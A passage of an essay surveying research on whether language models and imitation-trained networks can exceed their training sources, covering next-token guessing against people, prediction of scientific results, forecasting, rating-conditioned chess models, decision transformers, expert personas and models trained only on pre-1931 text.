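Counting right guesses is also a flawed way to compare people with models, because people don't think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. That may be partly because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

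Practice made little difference. Seven players made over 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. But people who call a chess or Go program superhuman are comparing it with players who have trained for years, and nobody has practiced guessing tokens for that long. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people could beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger ones. They also cite Goldstein and colleagues (2022), who found that on a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's guesses 36%.

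### What later tests add

*Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) avoided the problem with tokens by asking 184 volunteers to guess the next character. The sentences came from news articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Nine models had losses between 0.72 and 0.98 bits per character. The number of guesses a person needs doesn't reveal the exact probabilities they gave each character, so the human results gave only a range, from 0.60 to 1.20 bits, which includes the losses of all nine models.

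The upper end of that range also depends on which sessions the researchers include. It is 1.20 after they discard the worst 65% of sessions, 1.83 if they discard none of these, and 0.90 if they keep only the best fifth. The best fifth would match some of the smaller models, but may include people who were lucky or who looked up the sentences online, as some participants said they could. The experiment is consistent with models being better than most people, but it can't show how they compare with the best.

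People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times roughly show what they predicted without requiring skill at an unfamiliar game. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies that compare these times with models' probabilities. At first, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Since about 2022 the relationship has reversed, because powerful models assign high probabilities to words that slow readers down.

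Oh and Linzen explain this mainly by memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore much more likely than a typical reader to expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". It can also look back at every earlier word of a long text, while a reader forgets some of them. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) that models' predictions kept improving with more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. Claude Shannon, who introduced the guessing game in 1951, had thought the benefit levelled off at about 100 characters.

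Language models predict ordinary text better than people do, but much of that lead may come from remembering more rather than reasoning better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same doubt about Shlegeris and colleagues' result, and adds that a model could beat people at predicting tokens and still plan poorly.

### Predicting the results of research

Memorisation helps less in predicting the results of experiments that nobody has yet reported. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with a different result, for example by reversing the roles of two brain regions. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract.

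The 171 neuroscientists who took part were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the abstract in question raised the human score to 66.2%. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%. The researchers computed each model's perplexity on both versions of each abstract and counted the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice.

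A group of experts would do better than one. If each expert has a 63.4% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, a majority vote of five experts is right 74% of the time, and it takes eleven experts to beat the models' 81.4%. Real experts share some mistakes, so the number needed is probably higher. Beating experts is a much stronger result than beating an average web user at guessing tokens.

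The models don't seem to have memorised the answers. They did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated before publication, than on later ones. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also beat the experts.

It is less clear that the models were predicting how brains work. Abstracts are written by people who already know the result, so the opening sentences may hint at it. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the versions. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the models combine the methods and background with the findings, but losing the hints would also make the models do worse. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on the test, so a model can succeed without reading an abstract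 in the order a scientist would.

Later studies tested predictions about AI research itself. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads about two research ideas and predicts which will score higher on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas, with a program that fetched relevant papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, much more often than the human experts. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models with only 8 billion parameters beat leading models at a similar task after training on past outcomes. These results show that a network can learn more from a record of successes and failures than from imitating text alone.

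In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025), models were given a description of a benchmark and had to predict the exact score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had obtained on it. On benchmark results from 2025, GPT-5 was off by 14.8 points on average, while always guessing the mean score would have been off by 23. In a pilot study, seven PhD students made 20 predictions each and were off by 19.6 points on average, only slightly better than the 21.7 from always guessing the mean. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same items. Park and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and it is weak evidence of how senior researchers would do.

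The models' lead disappears on a harder test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. This difference matters more than a few points of average accuracy to someone deciding what to do next, because an expert who acts only on the safest predictions will usually be right, while a model's predictions will mostly be wrong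 even when it rates the outcome as predictable.

### Forecasting world events

Events in politics and business are closer to what a planner has to predict. Forecasting systems that add software around a model predict these events better than general-purpose models alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts people and machines on one scale, based loosely on Metaculus results.

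| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general-purpose model | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team | 40 to 50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Some of these numbers are guesses, according to the essay, so small differences between them mean little. On this scale, the best AI systems outperform the crowd but not the professionals, which is already enough to beat almost any individual.

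How much better language models could get at forecasting depends on how predictable the world is. The essay gives about a 70% chance that AI will eventually forecast far better than the best people, and offers three rough guesses at the highest possible score: 56, 65 and 85. In its example, a prediction market, where people bet on events, gives a 50% chance to something that will happen. Forecasters with those three scores would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. An edge of this size would make a fortune for someone placing thousands of bets, but would help much less with a plan that depends on one election. The essay adds that such a forecaster might also notice risks that nobody had thought to ask about, a benefit that a market price can't measure.

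### Knowing many fields and knowing one

Part of the models' advantage comes from pooling what many people have written. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests this kind of pooled knowledge. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed to its roughly 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains why the first models tested scored low.

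Few people could answer many questions outside their own subject, so a model can beat every individual on an exam that covers many subjects without matching any specialist in their own field. Suppose an exam covers ten fields equally, and each specialist gets 90% of the questions right in one field and 10% in the other nine. Each specialist scores 18% overall, while a model that gets 60% in every field scores 60%.

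| Who answers | Score in one field | Score on the whole exam |
|---|---|---|
| That field's specialist | 90% | 18% |
| The model | 60% | 60% |
| Ten specialists, each in their own field | 90% | 90% |

Overall, the model scores more than three times as high as any one specialist and meets Cunningham's strong standard. But each specialist still outscores it in their own field, so it falls short of the super-strong standard. A high score on a broad exam therefore can't show that a model knows more than people collectively do. That would require comparing the model with the right specialist on each question. The neuroscience test came closer to making this comparison, and the models scored higher than the people did.

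Breadth is more useful when a problem requires several fields. Ten specialists have to explain things to each other, and may not realise that a colleague has the knowledge they need. A model has knowledge of all ten fields in one network, but Abreu and colleagues' invented-world experiment showed that a network can learn two facts and still fail to combine them.

### Whose ability the tests measure

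These tests measured different things, and only some of them involved a character.

| Test | How the model answered | Training and help beyond imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Next token (Shlegeris and colleagues) | Researchers read its probabilities | None |
| Neuroscience abstracts (Luo and colleagues) | Researchers read its probabilities | None for base models, tuning for chat models |
| AI research ideas (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*) | It chose between two ideas | Training on past outcomes, search for papers |
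| Benchmark scores (Park and colleagues) | It wrote an answer | Reward training, search in some runs |
| New experiments (Sehwag and colleagues) | It wrote an answer | Reward training for leading models, background notes in some runs |

The next-token result is the clearest evidence about a predictor, but it may imply little about the characters it simulates. GPT-2 predicted tokens better than people did, but people write more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over every plausible one, including details that don't affect the quality of the text. In 2022, a model could therefore be superhuman at predicting tokens while its characters wrote worse than most adults.

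The neuroscience result has a similar gap. Luo and colleagues began each abstract with a line telling the model that it was a neuroscientist, but the model wrote nothing in that role. They measured which of two finished abstracts it found less surprising. If a user asked this character what an experiment would show, it might share its profession's errors, like the astronomer asked about Venus. Models tuned for conversation scored two to four percentage points lower than their base versions, and Luo and colleagues suspect that the tuning interferes with scientific inference.

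How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy may also depend on how researchers measure that confidence. In the neuroscience test, models were more likely to be right when the two versions differed more in perplexity, so their probabilities were a useful guide to accuracy. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence, the ratings were almost uninformative. Perhaps the predictor has knowledge that its characters don't report, but the two studies used different models and questions. Park and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5's errors were smaller when its stated confidence was higher.

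When a model writes its own answer, the result measures a character, usually the assistant. GPT-5's forecasts of benchmark scores show that an assistant can do better than some trained people. Neither search nor long reasoning explains much of this advantage. On results from 2023 and 2024, GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points. It rose to 15.0 when Park and colleagues cut the model's reasoning to a minimum, and fell to 14.0 when they let it search for papers. Search can also inflate a score. GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the papers containing the answers identifiable, so the researchers replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers.

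The researchers could not switch off GPT-5's reward training in the same way. Its forecasts may draw on knowledge the network gained by predicting text, habits it gained from rewards, or both. To separate these, researchers would need to give one network the same questions before and after reward training, and compare the probabilities it assigns with the answers its characters write.

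## Whether a model can be asked for a better character than any it has seen

A predictor may have abilities that its characters don't use, so it matters whether a user can bring out those abilities by asking for a better character. Chess is a good test because a rating specifies how strong the player should be, and an engine can grade the moves. Asking for a stronger player works well when the training data includes players that strong, but there is much weaker evidence that it works for players stronger than any in the data.

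### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained two small language models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The models saw only the written moves and learned to predict the next character of text. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and usually beat Stockfish's lowest level, which plays at a rating of about 1300.

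The text didn't include the players' ratings. To test whether the larger model estimated them anyway, Karvonen used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Training had therefore taught the network to infer skill from moves, as the theory of inferred authors would predict.

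Karvonen then altered the estimate. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the resulting skill vector to the network's activations should make the network continue a game as if the players were stronger. The table gives the larger model's score against Stockfish's lowest level. Each result covers 5,000 games, with draws counting as half a win.

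| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The vector helped most after random moves. Karvonen attributes this to the model treating random moves as a sign of weak players and predicting more weak play. The rating probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the vector corrects the model's estimate of skill and restores much of the lost strength.

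From the standard position, the gain was under three percentage points. By the usual rating formula, the resulting score of 72.3% against an engine rated 1300 implies a rating of about 1470, below the training games' average of 1690. Engine and Lichess ratings don't match exactly, but Karvonen also judges the model to be weaker than the average player in its training data. The skill vector therefore raised play above the level the context implied, but not above that of the best players in the data.

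### Ability that a low rating leaves unused

Maia-2, a successor to the Maia networks, takes the players' rating category as input along with the board, so a user can ask it for a weak or a strong player. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones, to find out whether the weak character lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it.

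The researchers trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of its parameters. At the lowest ratings, the network then chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. The figure was 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on the network's internal states at the highest rating.

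So the weak character's mistakes are little evidence of what the network has computed. But the researchers trained the new layers on moves that Maia-2 already finds at its highest setting, so they could not reveal anything better than its strongest character. They also trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers were mostly worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. The probes tested for facts about the current board, such as threats, but not for plans several moves long.

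Asking for a stronger player also changes how the network computes its move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the requested rating in the newer Maia-3 from 700 to 2500. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads (the parts that move information between squares) in turn to see which ones affected a move. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered lay deeper in the eight-layer network. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the shift was about half a layer to nearly a full layer. All these ratings were within the range of the training data.

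### Why a label beyond the data guarantees nothing

Maia-3 will accept much higher ratings. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe how it represents a rating k:

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

Here e(weak) and e(strong) are two lists of numbers that the network learns during training. A rating of 0 gives the first list, a rating of 5000 gives the second, and 2500 gives an equal mixture. Monroe and colleagues call the upper end "engine-level", but the network learned from human games, and human ratings run only from about 500 to 3000, so no game in the data shows play at that level.

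The chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses the same method, with endpoints at ratings of 500 and 3000. A request for 3500 would be computed as 1.2 times the strong list minus 0.2 times the weak one, but the network was never trained to predict moves from that result.

The training loss doesn't determine how a network responds to a label higher than any in its data, because the loss is an average over that data. Suppose the data stops at a rating of 2000, and three networks make identical predictions at every rating up to that point. When asked for 2500, the first plays better than it did at 2000, the second plays the same, and the third plays nonsense. All three have the same loss. Which one a developer gets depends on the network's design and the training algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a target far above anything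 in the data "an extrapolation request" for this reason.

The chess studies don't show which of the three is typical. Monroe and colleagues measure how often Maia-3 predicts the move a person made (57.1% of the time), which doesn't test how it plays at a rating no person has. The rating-capped networks of Zhang and colleagues received no rating label, so nobody could ask them for a higher rating.

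### Asking for a record score

Researchers in reinforcement learning have directly tested whether a model can be asked for better performance than its data contains. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on recordings of video games and simulated robots. Before each action, the recording lists the return-to-go, the total score the player went on to earn from that point. After training, a user enters a desired score, and the program subtracts points from it as the network earns them. The network still learns only by imitation, and the score works as a label, like a chess rating.

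Asking for a high score can work very well when the data contains such scores. In one task, an agent must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. Agents moving at random succeeded 3.1% of the time. A network trained on 10,000 of these random attempts, each labeled with its result, succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success, while one trained to imitate the attempts without labels succeeded 1.6% of the time. So a character can succeed about thirty times as often as its sources. However, an imitator trained only on the successful attempts did just as well, at 95.1%. The label probably worked by picking out the good attempts, much as a prompt might specify a researcher's best days.

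Results are mixed for requests above the data's range. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues report that they could ask for more than the highest score in the data, and conclude that the network is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But the network's average score was only 2.5% of the way from random play to a professional gamer's score, and going slightly beyond such poor play is little evidence that a network could go beyond experts.

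*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tests such requests on a simulated walking robot. It compares the decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives the current state and the desired score together. On the dataset with the worst recordings, RvS did well until the requested score rose past roughly the best recorded score, and then its performance collapsed, while the decision transformer's performance stayed level.

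Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer was ignoring requested scores it had never seen in training, which it could do because it received the score as a separate token. To test this, they built a version that merged the score with the state. Its performance also fell quickly once the requested score left the range of the data. The original network's steady performance was therefore probably not a sign that it had learned how to reach a higher score. They then designed a training method to keep performance level when the requested score is too high. They think it may be impossible to get performance that keeps rising with the request from poor data.

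*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a small theoretical example, a two-step game in which the best possible total is 2 but every recorded game from the opening position totals 1. Half of these games begin with one action and half with the other. If a network treats the unfamiliar request for 2 like the familiar request for 1, it will choose its first action at random, although only one action may lead to the best result. The conclusion depends on that assumption about how the network generalises.

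### Asking for success and asking for luck

A request for success is safer when success is exactly what the user wants and the data contains some. Let π(a) be how often the sources choose option a, and p(a) the chance that it succeeds. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor that is told the attempt succeeded chooses a with probability π(a)p(a) / E[p], where E is the average over the sources' choices. Its own success rate is then

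E[p²] / E[p] ≥ E[p]

The inequality holds because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. Asking for success therefore can't make the predictor worse than its average source, though it may help very little. In the earlier chess example, where only 1% of players find the brilliant move, telling the predictor that White won raises White's winning rate from 50.4% to 50.7%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that this kind of request makes a cautious improvement, which is too small when the choice of action has little influence on the outcome.

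Asking a predictor for a very high score can lead to worse results when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a safe plan always earns 60, while a gamble earns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Only gamblers earned 100 in the training data, so a predictor asked for 100 always gambles and earns 10 on average. Similarly, someone who asks for a plan that led to a spectacular triumph may get a bad plan that needs a lot of luck to work.

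Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network on 41 Atari games, using recordings of other AI agents at every stage from beginner to expert. They got better results by letting the network predict which scores were likely from the current position, and then favouring the higher ones, than by asking for a fixed score. They multiplied the predicted probability of each score by a weight, which was about 22,000 times larger for the top score than for the bottom one. A score with a predicted probability of zero still could not be chosen.

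The network reached 126% of human performance on a typical game, compared with 101% for its training data. In several games, its three best runs also beat the best score in the data by a wide margin. It did better when it learned from all the recordings than from only the top tenth, so the label's benefit went beyond selecting good examples. This is the best evidence that an imitator can, when asked, play better than the examples it learned from. However, the games have simple rules and give frequent points, and the gain came from requests that were plausible according to the network's own predictions.

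### Expert personas

For a language model, the equivalent of a rating label is a prompt that tells it to answer as an expert. Early results, including the more truthful answers from "Professor Smith" and janus's anecdote about the "super-smart AI", were promising. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model in the anecdote first continued a text about the question, then continued one in which someone clever answered it.

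More recent models seem to gain much less. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The shortest persona lowered it least. On MT-Bench, where a grader rates written answers out of ten, long personas raised ratings in five of eight categories, including extracting information from a text (up 0.65) and science (up 0.60). They lowered ratings in coding (down 0.65), humanities (down 0.20) and mathematics (down 0.10). The effects also varied with the model and the persona's position in the prompt.

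These results are roughly what we should expect if the default character is already an expert. Suppose experts answer 80% of a set of questions correctly and other people answer 40%. A base model that assigns a 10% probability to the author being an expert will score 44% (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40). Telling it that the author is an expert adds 36 points. If reward training has already raised that probability to 95%, the model scores 78%, and the same prompt adds only two points. A side effect of the persona, such as a shift toward sounding authoritative, could easily cancel that gain.

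Expert prompts may therefore fail on such a model only because its developers have already made the same request, so the failure doesn't show that descriptions have no effect on characters. It does suggest that praise won't turn a commercial assistant into a much more capable character. The assistant may already be using all of the predictor's ability, or the word "expert" may be too weak to draw out the rest. Exam scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

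### Characters that know too much

Simulated characters can also be more capable than the people they portray even when no one asks them to be. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes an attempt to reproduce a study in which 52 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. People's guesses to such questions usually vary widely, even when their average is accurate. But most of the participants simulated with LM-6, the model that showed the largest effect, gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions. The paper calls this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and reports more of it in models that are larger and more thoroughly tuned to be assistants.

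A model playing a character from the past may give that character knowledge of the future. *TimeChara* (2024) tests whether models can play a character at a fixed point in a story. In one example, Harry Potter, in his fifth year at school, mentions his wife, whom he marries much later. In another, Julius Caesar discusses his favourite film. The paper's proposed method reduced such errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

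This matters to teachers because some software has students learn by teaching a simulated beginner. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the beginner is too competent, students may stop explaining and accept its answers. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" an expert's methods, so they still shape its reasoning when it plays a novice. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (2026) calls the result "competence leakage" and counts it as a fault even when the answer is correct.

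This is strong evidence that a character can be more capable than the person it portrays. It is much weaker evidence that a character can exceed its sources, because the training text includes both the number of bones in the body and the name of Harry's wife. These errors are also poor predictions. The fifth-year Harry of the novels never mentions a wife, so a better predictor would make this mistake less often unless later training encouraged it.

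The chess model Maia-2 shows that a simulated character's ability can match the character much more closely than it does in language models. Its weak players blunder even though the network still represents the threats they overlook. Maia-2 was trained on games in which every player had a reliable rating, whereas most internet text comes with no measure of its author's ability. This shortage of accurate labels may partly explain why language models give characters knowledge they shouldn't have.

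### An experiment that would decide the point

A chess experiment could test whether asking a model for a stronger player than any in its training data makes it play better. Researchers would train a network on rated human games, leaving out every player above 1500, and represent the ratings as Maia-3 does, so that 2000 is still a valid request. They would ask for players rated 1500, 1800, 2000 and 2500, and measure how well each one plays against an engine. The temperature would have to stay at 1, because lowering it can improve play by removing scattered mistakes.

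To find out what the predictor could do, researchers would then retrain only its last layer on an engine's best moves and test it on new positions. Doing the same with an untrained copy of the predictor would show how much the new layer had learned from the engine's moves alone.

| Asking for 2000 | Retraining the last layer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Play improves well beyond 1500 | Either result | Characters can exceed the data on request |
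| Little or no improvement | Play improves well beyond 1500 | The predictor has the ability, but the label doesn't reach it |
| Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement | The predictor probably lacks the ability |

The researchers should repeat the experiment with networks of several sizes. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what much better predictors would learn, so a failure in one small network would be weak evidence against it. If ability after retraining kept rising with network size but the response to the label did not improve, then better prediction alone would not be enough to produce superhuman characters on request.

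## Whether old text alone can yield ideas its authors lacked

A chess player stronger than any in the training data would still be playing a game the data describes. A scientific discovery demands more, because the idea itself is missing from the sources. Modern models are hard to test for this ability, since their training data covers every famous discovery and they may only be recalling it. One way to avoid this is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery.

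### The Einstein test

*The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed giving a machine everything people knew before relativity and asking it for a theory at least as general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, brought the idea to a wider audience in February 2026, when he suggested ending the training data in 1911 and asking for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, 2026). Hassabis expects success to require planning like AlphaGo's as well as a language model, so he did not mean it as a test of imitation alone.

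The text available by 1911 already included Einstein's 1905 work on special relativity and his later argument that gravity bends light. If a model trained on that text produced general relativity, it would reach an idea that none of the text's authors had yet had, but it would only match what the best of them, Einstein, achieved with four more years of work.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models will fail such tests because of how they work. He distinguishes induction (generalising from many cases), deduction (working out what follows from premises) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). He accepts that a modern model could plausibly make the deductions if given Einstein's premises. But there were too few observations to reach those premises by induction, and he considers language models "structurally incapable" of reaching them by abduction.

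The historical point is persuasive, but the claim that a model can't produce the new idea is too strong. A language model gives every possible sentence some probability, including one that states the right premise. The difficulty is making that sentence likely enough to appear, and then recognising it among the wrong ones. Both are matters of degree, so experiments can measure progress.

### Models that stop before the discovery

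Several groups have now trained language models on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest model, talkie, on English books, newspapers, patents and other documents from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM. (This is not the Luo of the neuroscience test.) Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 to see whether it could arrive at modern physics. Mr. Chatterbox was trained on Victorian books, and Willison (2026) gives the size of its training text.

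Luo and colleagues asked these models about historical events from before their cutoffs. The last column shows how often the best version of each model gave the right year and some correct detail.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Tokens of text | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% |
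| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 2.93 billion | 0.2% |

Later text easily gets into collections of old text. An old book may have a modern preface, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by asking about events after each cutoff. By their strict standard, TypewriterLM answered at most 0.1% of 1,168 such questions, or about one. They traced one leaked answer, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a periodical that the catalogue had dated by its first issue.

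Their check could miss a lot, because a model that recalls only 6% of the events it should recall may also have absorbed later facts that it can't recall. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) measures surprise instead, using Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Its test includes 14 modern words, such as "penicillin" and "radar", that were not among the filter's search terms. One model's loss on these words was about 4.0 bits per byte, compared with 0.9 on words from the period. This is good evidence that the modern words were rare or absent in the training text, though later ideas can still get into that text without their modern names.

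Leaked knowledge would normally help a model, so it casts more doubt on successes than on failures.

### What they managed

Hla gave his model observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, relays the results from *Nature*. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing physics that sounded right but did not connect the observations.

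Even the good answer is weak evidence that imitation alone can yield new ideas. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so the old text already contained a related idea. Hla also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, the kind of hint that *The Einstein Test* warns against. And his project went beyond imitation, since the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained with rewards for explaining such contradictions, including the photoelectric effect.

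Levine and colleagues tested a task further from the training text by having models trained on text from before the computer age write Python programs. Each prompt included a few example programs, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. People in 1930 knew how to reverse a cipher, so talkie was applying an old idea in a notation it had seen only in the prompt. Results improved slowly with model size but stayed far below those of similar models trained on web text.

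Talkie also predicted the future poorly, at least in conversation. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our* (2026), it predicted a 2026 with railways and steamships. It rated a second world war unlikely, although it named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Some text about that war had leaked into its training data, so the predictor may have contained information that the war happened, even though the character answered as someone in 1930 would.

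### What a small model's failure shows

These models struggle with much easier work than physics research. On a set of grade-school science questions where guessing would get about 25%, Luo and colleagues report 43% for TypewriterLM and 56% for talkie, both as base models. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters, got 77%. With scores this low, the two older-text models would be expected to fail to find general relativity, and that failure would not be evidence that they lack originality.

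Poor data explains some of the weakness. Old books reach the models through scanning software that garbles many words. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also trained a twin of talkie on web text, and the twin did better overall even after they removed questions that made no sense in 1930.

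Some of the weakness may lie in the characters. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie's written answers to its knowledge questions scored between 20 and 23, while those of two large modern models scored 94 and 98. Yet talkie's base version came first in every category among the models scored by their probabilities. The two comparisons involve different sets of models, but they suggest that talkie's written answers understate what the predictor has learned about its own period.

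A fairer test would first give the model Einstein's premises and ask it to work out their consequences, which Zahavy accepts a language model could do. If the model passes but never proposes the premises itself in thousands of attempts, his argument gains real support; if it fails this first step, its failure to find the premises is little evidence about whether imitation can produce new ideas. Almost every physicist of the time also failed to find the theory, so the test should include easier discoveries. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions such as the helicopter and xerography, the process behind photocopiers.

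Larger models will help only up to a point, because the supply of text from before 1911 is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than the best modern models. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another kind of test, in which a system has to find simple laws in an artificial world. Researchers can make as many of these worlds as they like, and the answers won't already be in any book.

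### Facts that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran a small experiment of this kind with language models. They gave Paris a meaningless name and trained a model on sentences that each stated the renamed city's distance from one known city. No sentence identified the city as Paris. After training, the model could identify it and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning.

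Together, the distances imply the city's identity. A city about 340 km from London could be anywhere on a circle around London. If it is also about 1,050 km from Madrid, it must be at one of the two points where that circle crosses a circle around Madrid, and its distance from Rome determines which one. Training rewarded the model only for predicting distances, but identifying the city is a compact way to predict all of them.

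In other tasks, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated structures.

This result is the best reply to the idea that imitation only reproduces what somebody wrote. The new training was pure imitation, yet the character could state the hidden fact, so the knowledge was not confined to the predictor's probabilities. But the model had already learned about Paris and had to choose among places it could name, whereas Einstein had to find a description of gravity that nobody had formulated.

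A network can partly succeed at prediction by learning useful patterns for each case without finding the general law behind them. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on orbits from many imaginary solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system instead of recovering the law of gravitation. It learned from orbits rather than text, so a language model that had read about forces might do better.

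### Combinations that nobody wrote

New work can also combine old skills, and there are far too many possible combinations for people to have written them all. The number of ways to choose five skills from 1,000 is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would make 300 billion passages of 50 tokens. If each passage showed exactly five skills and no two showed the same five, they would cover under 4% of the possible five-skill combinations. Writers use some combinations repeatedly, so the true share would be lower.

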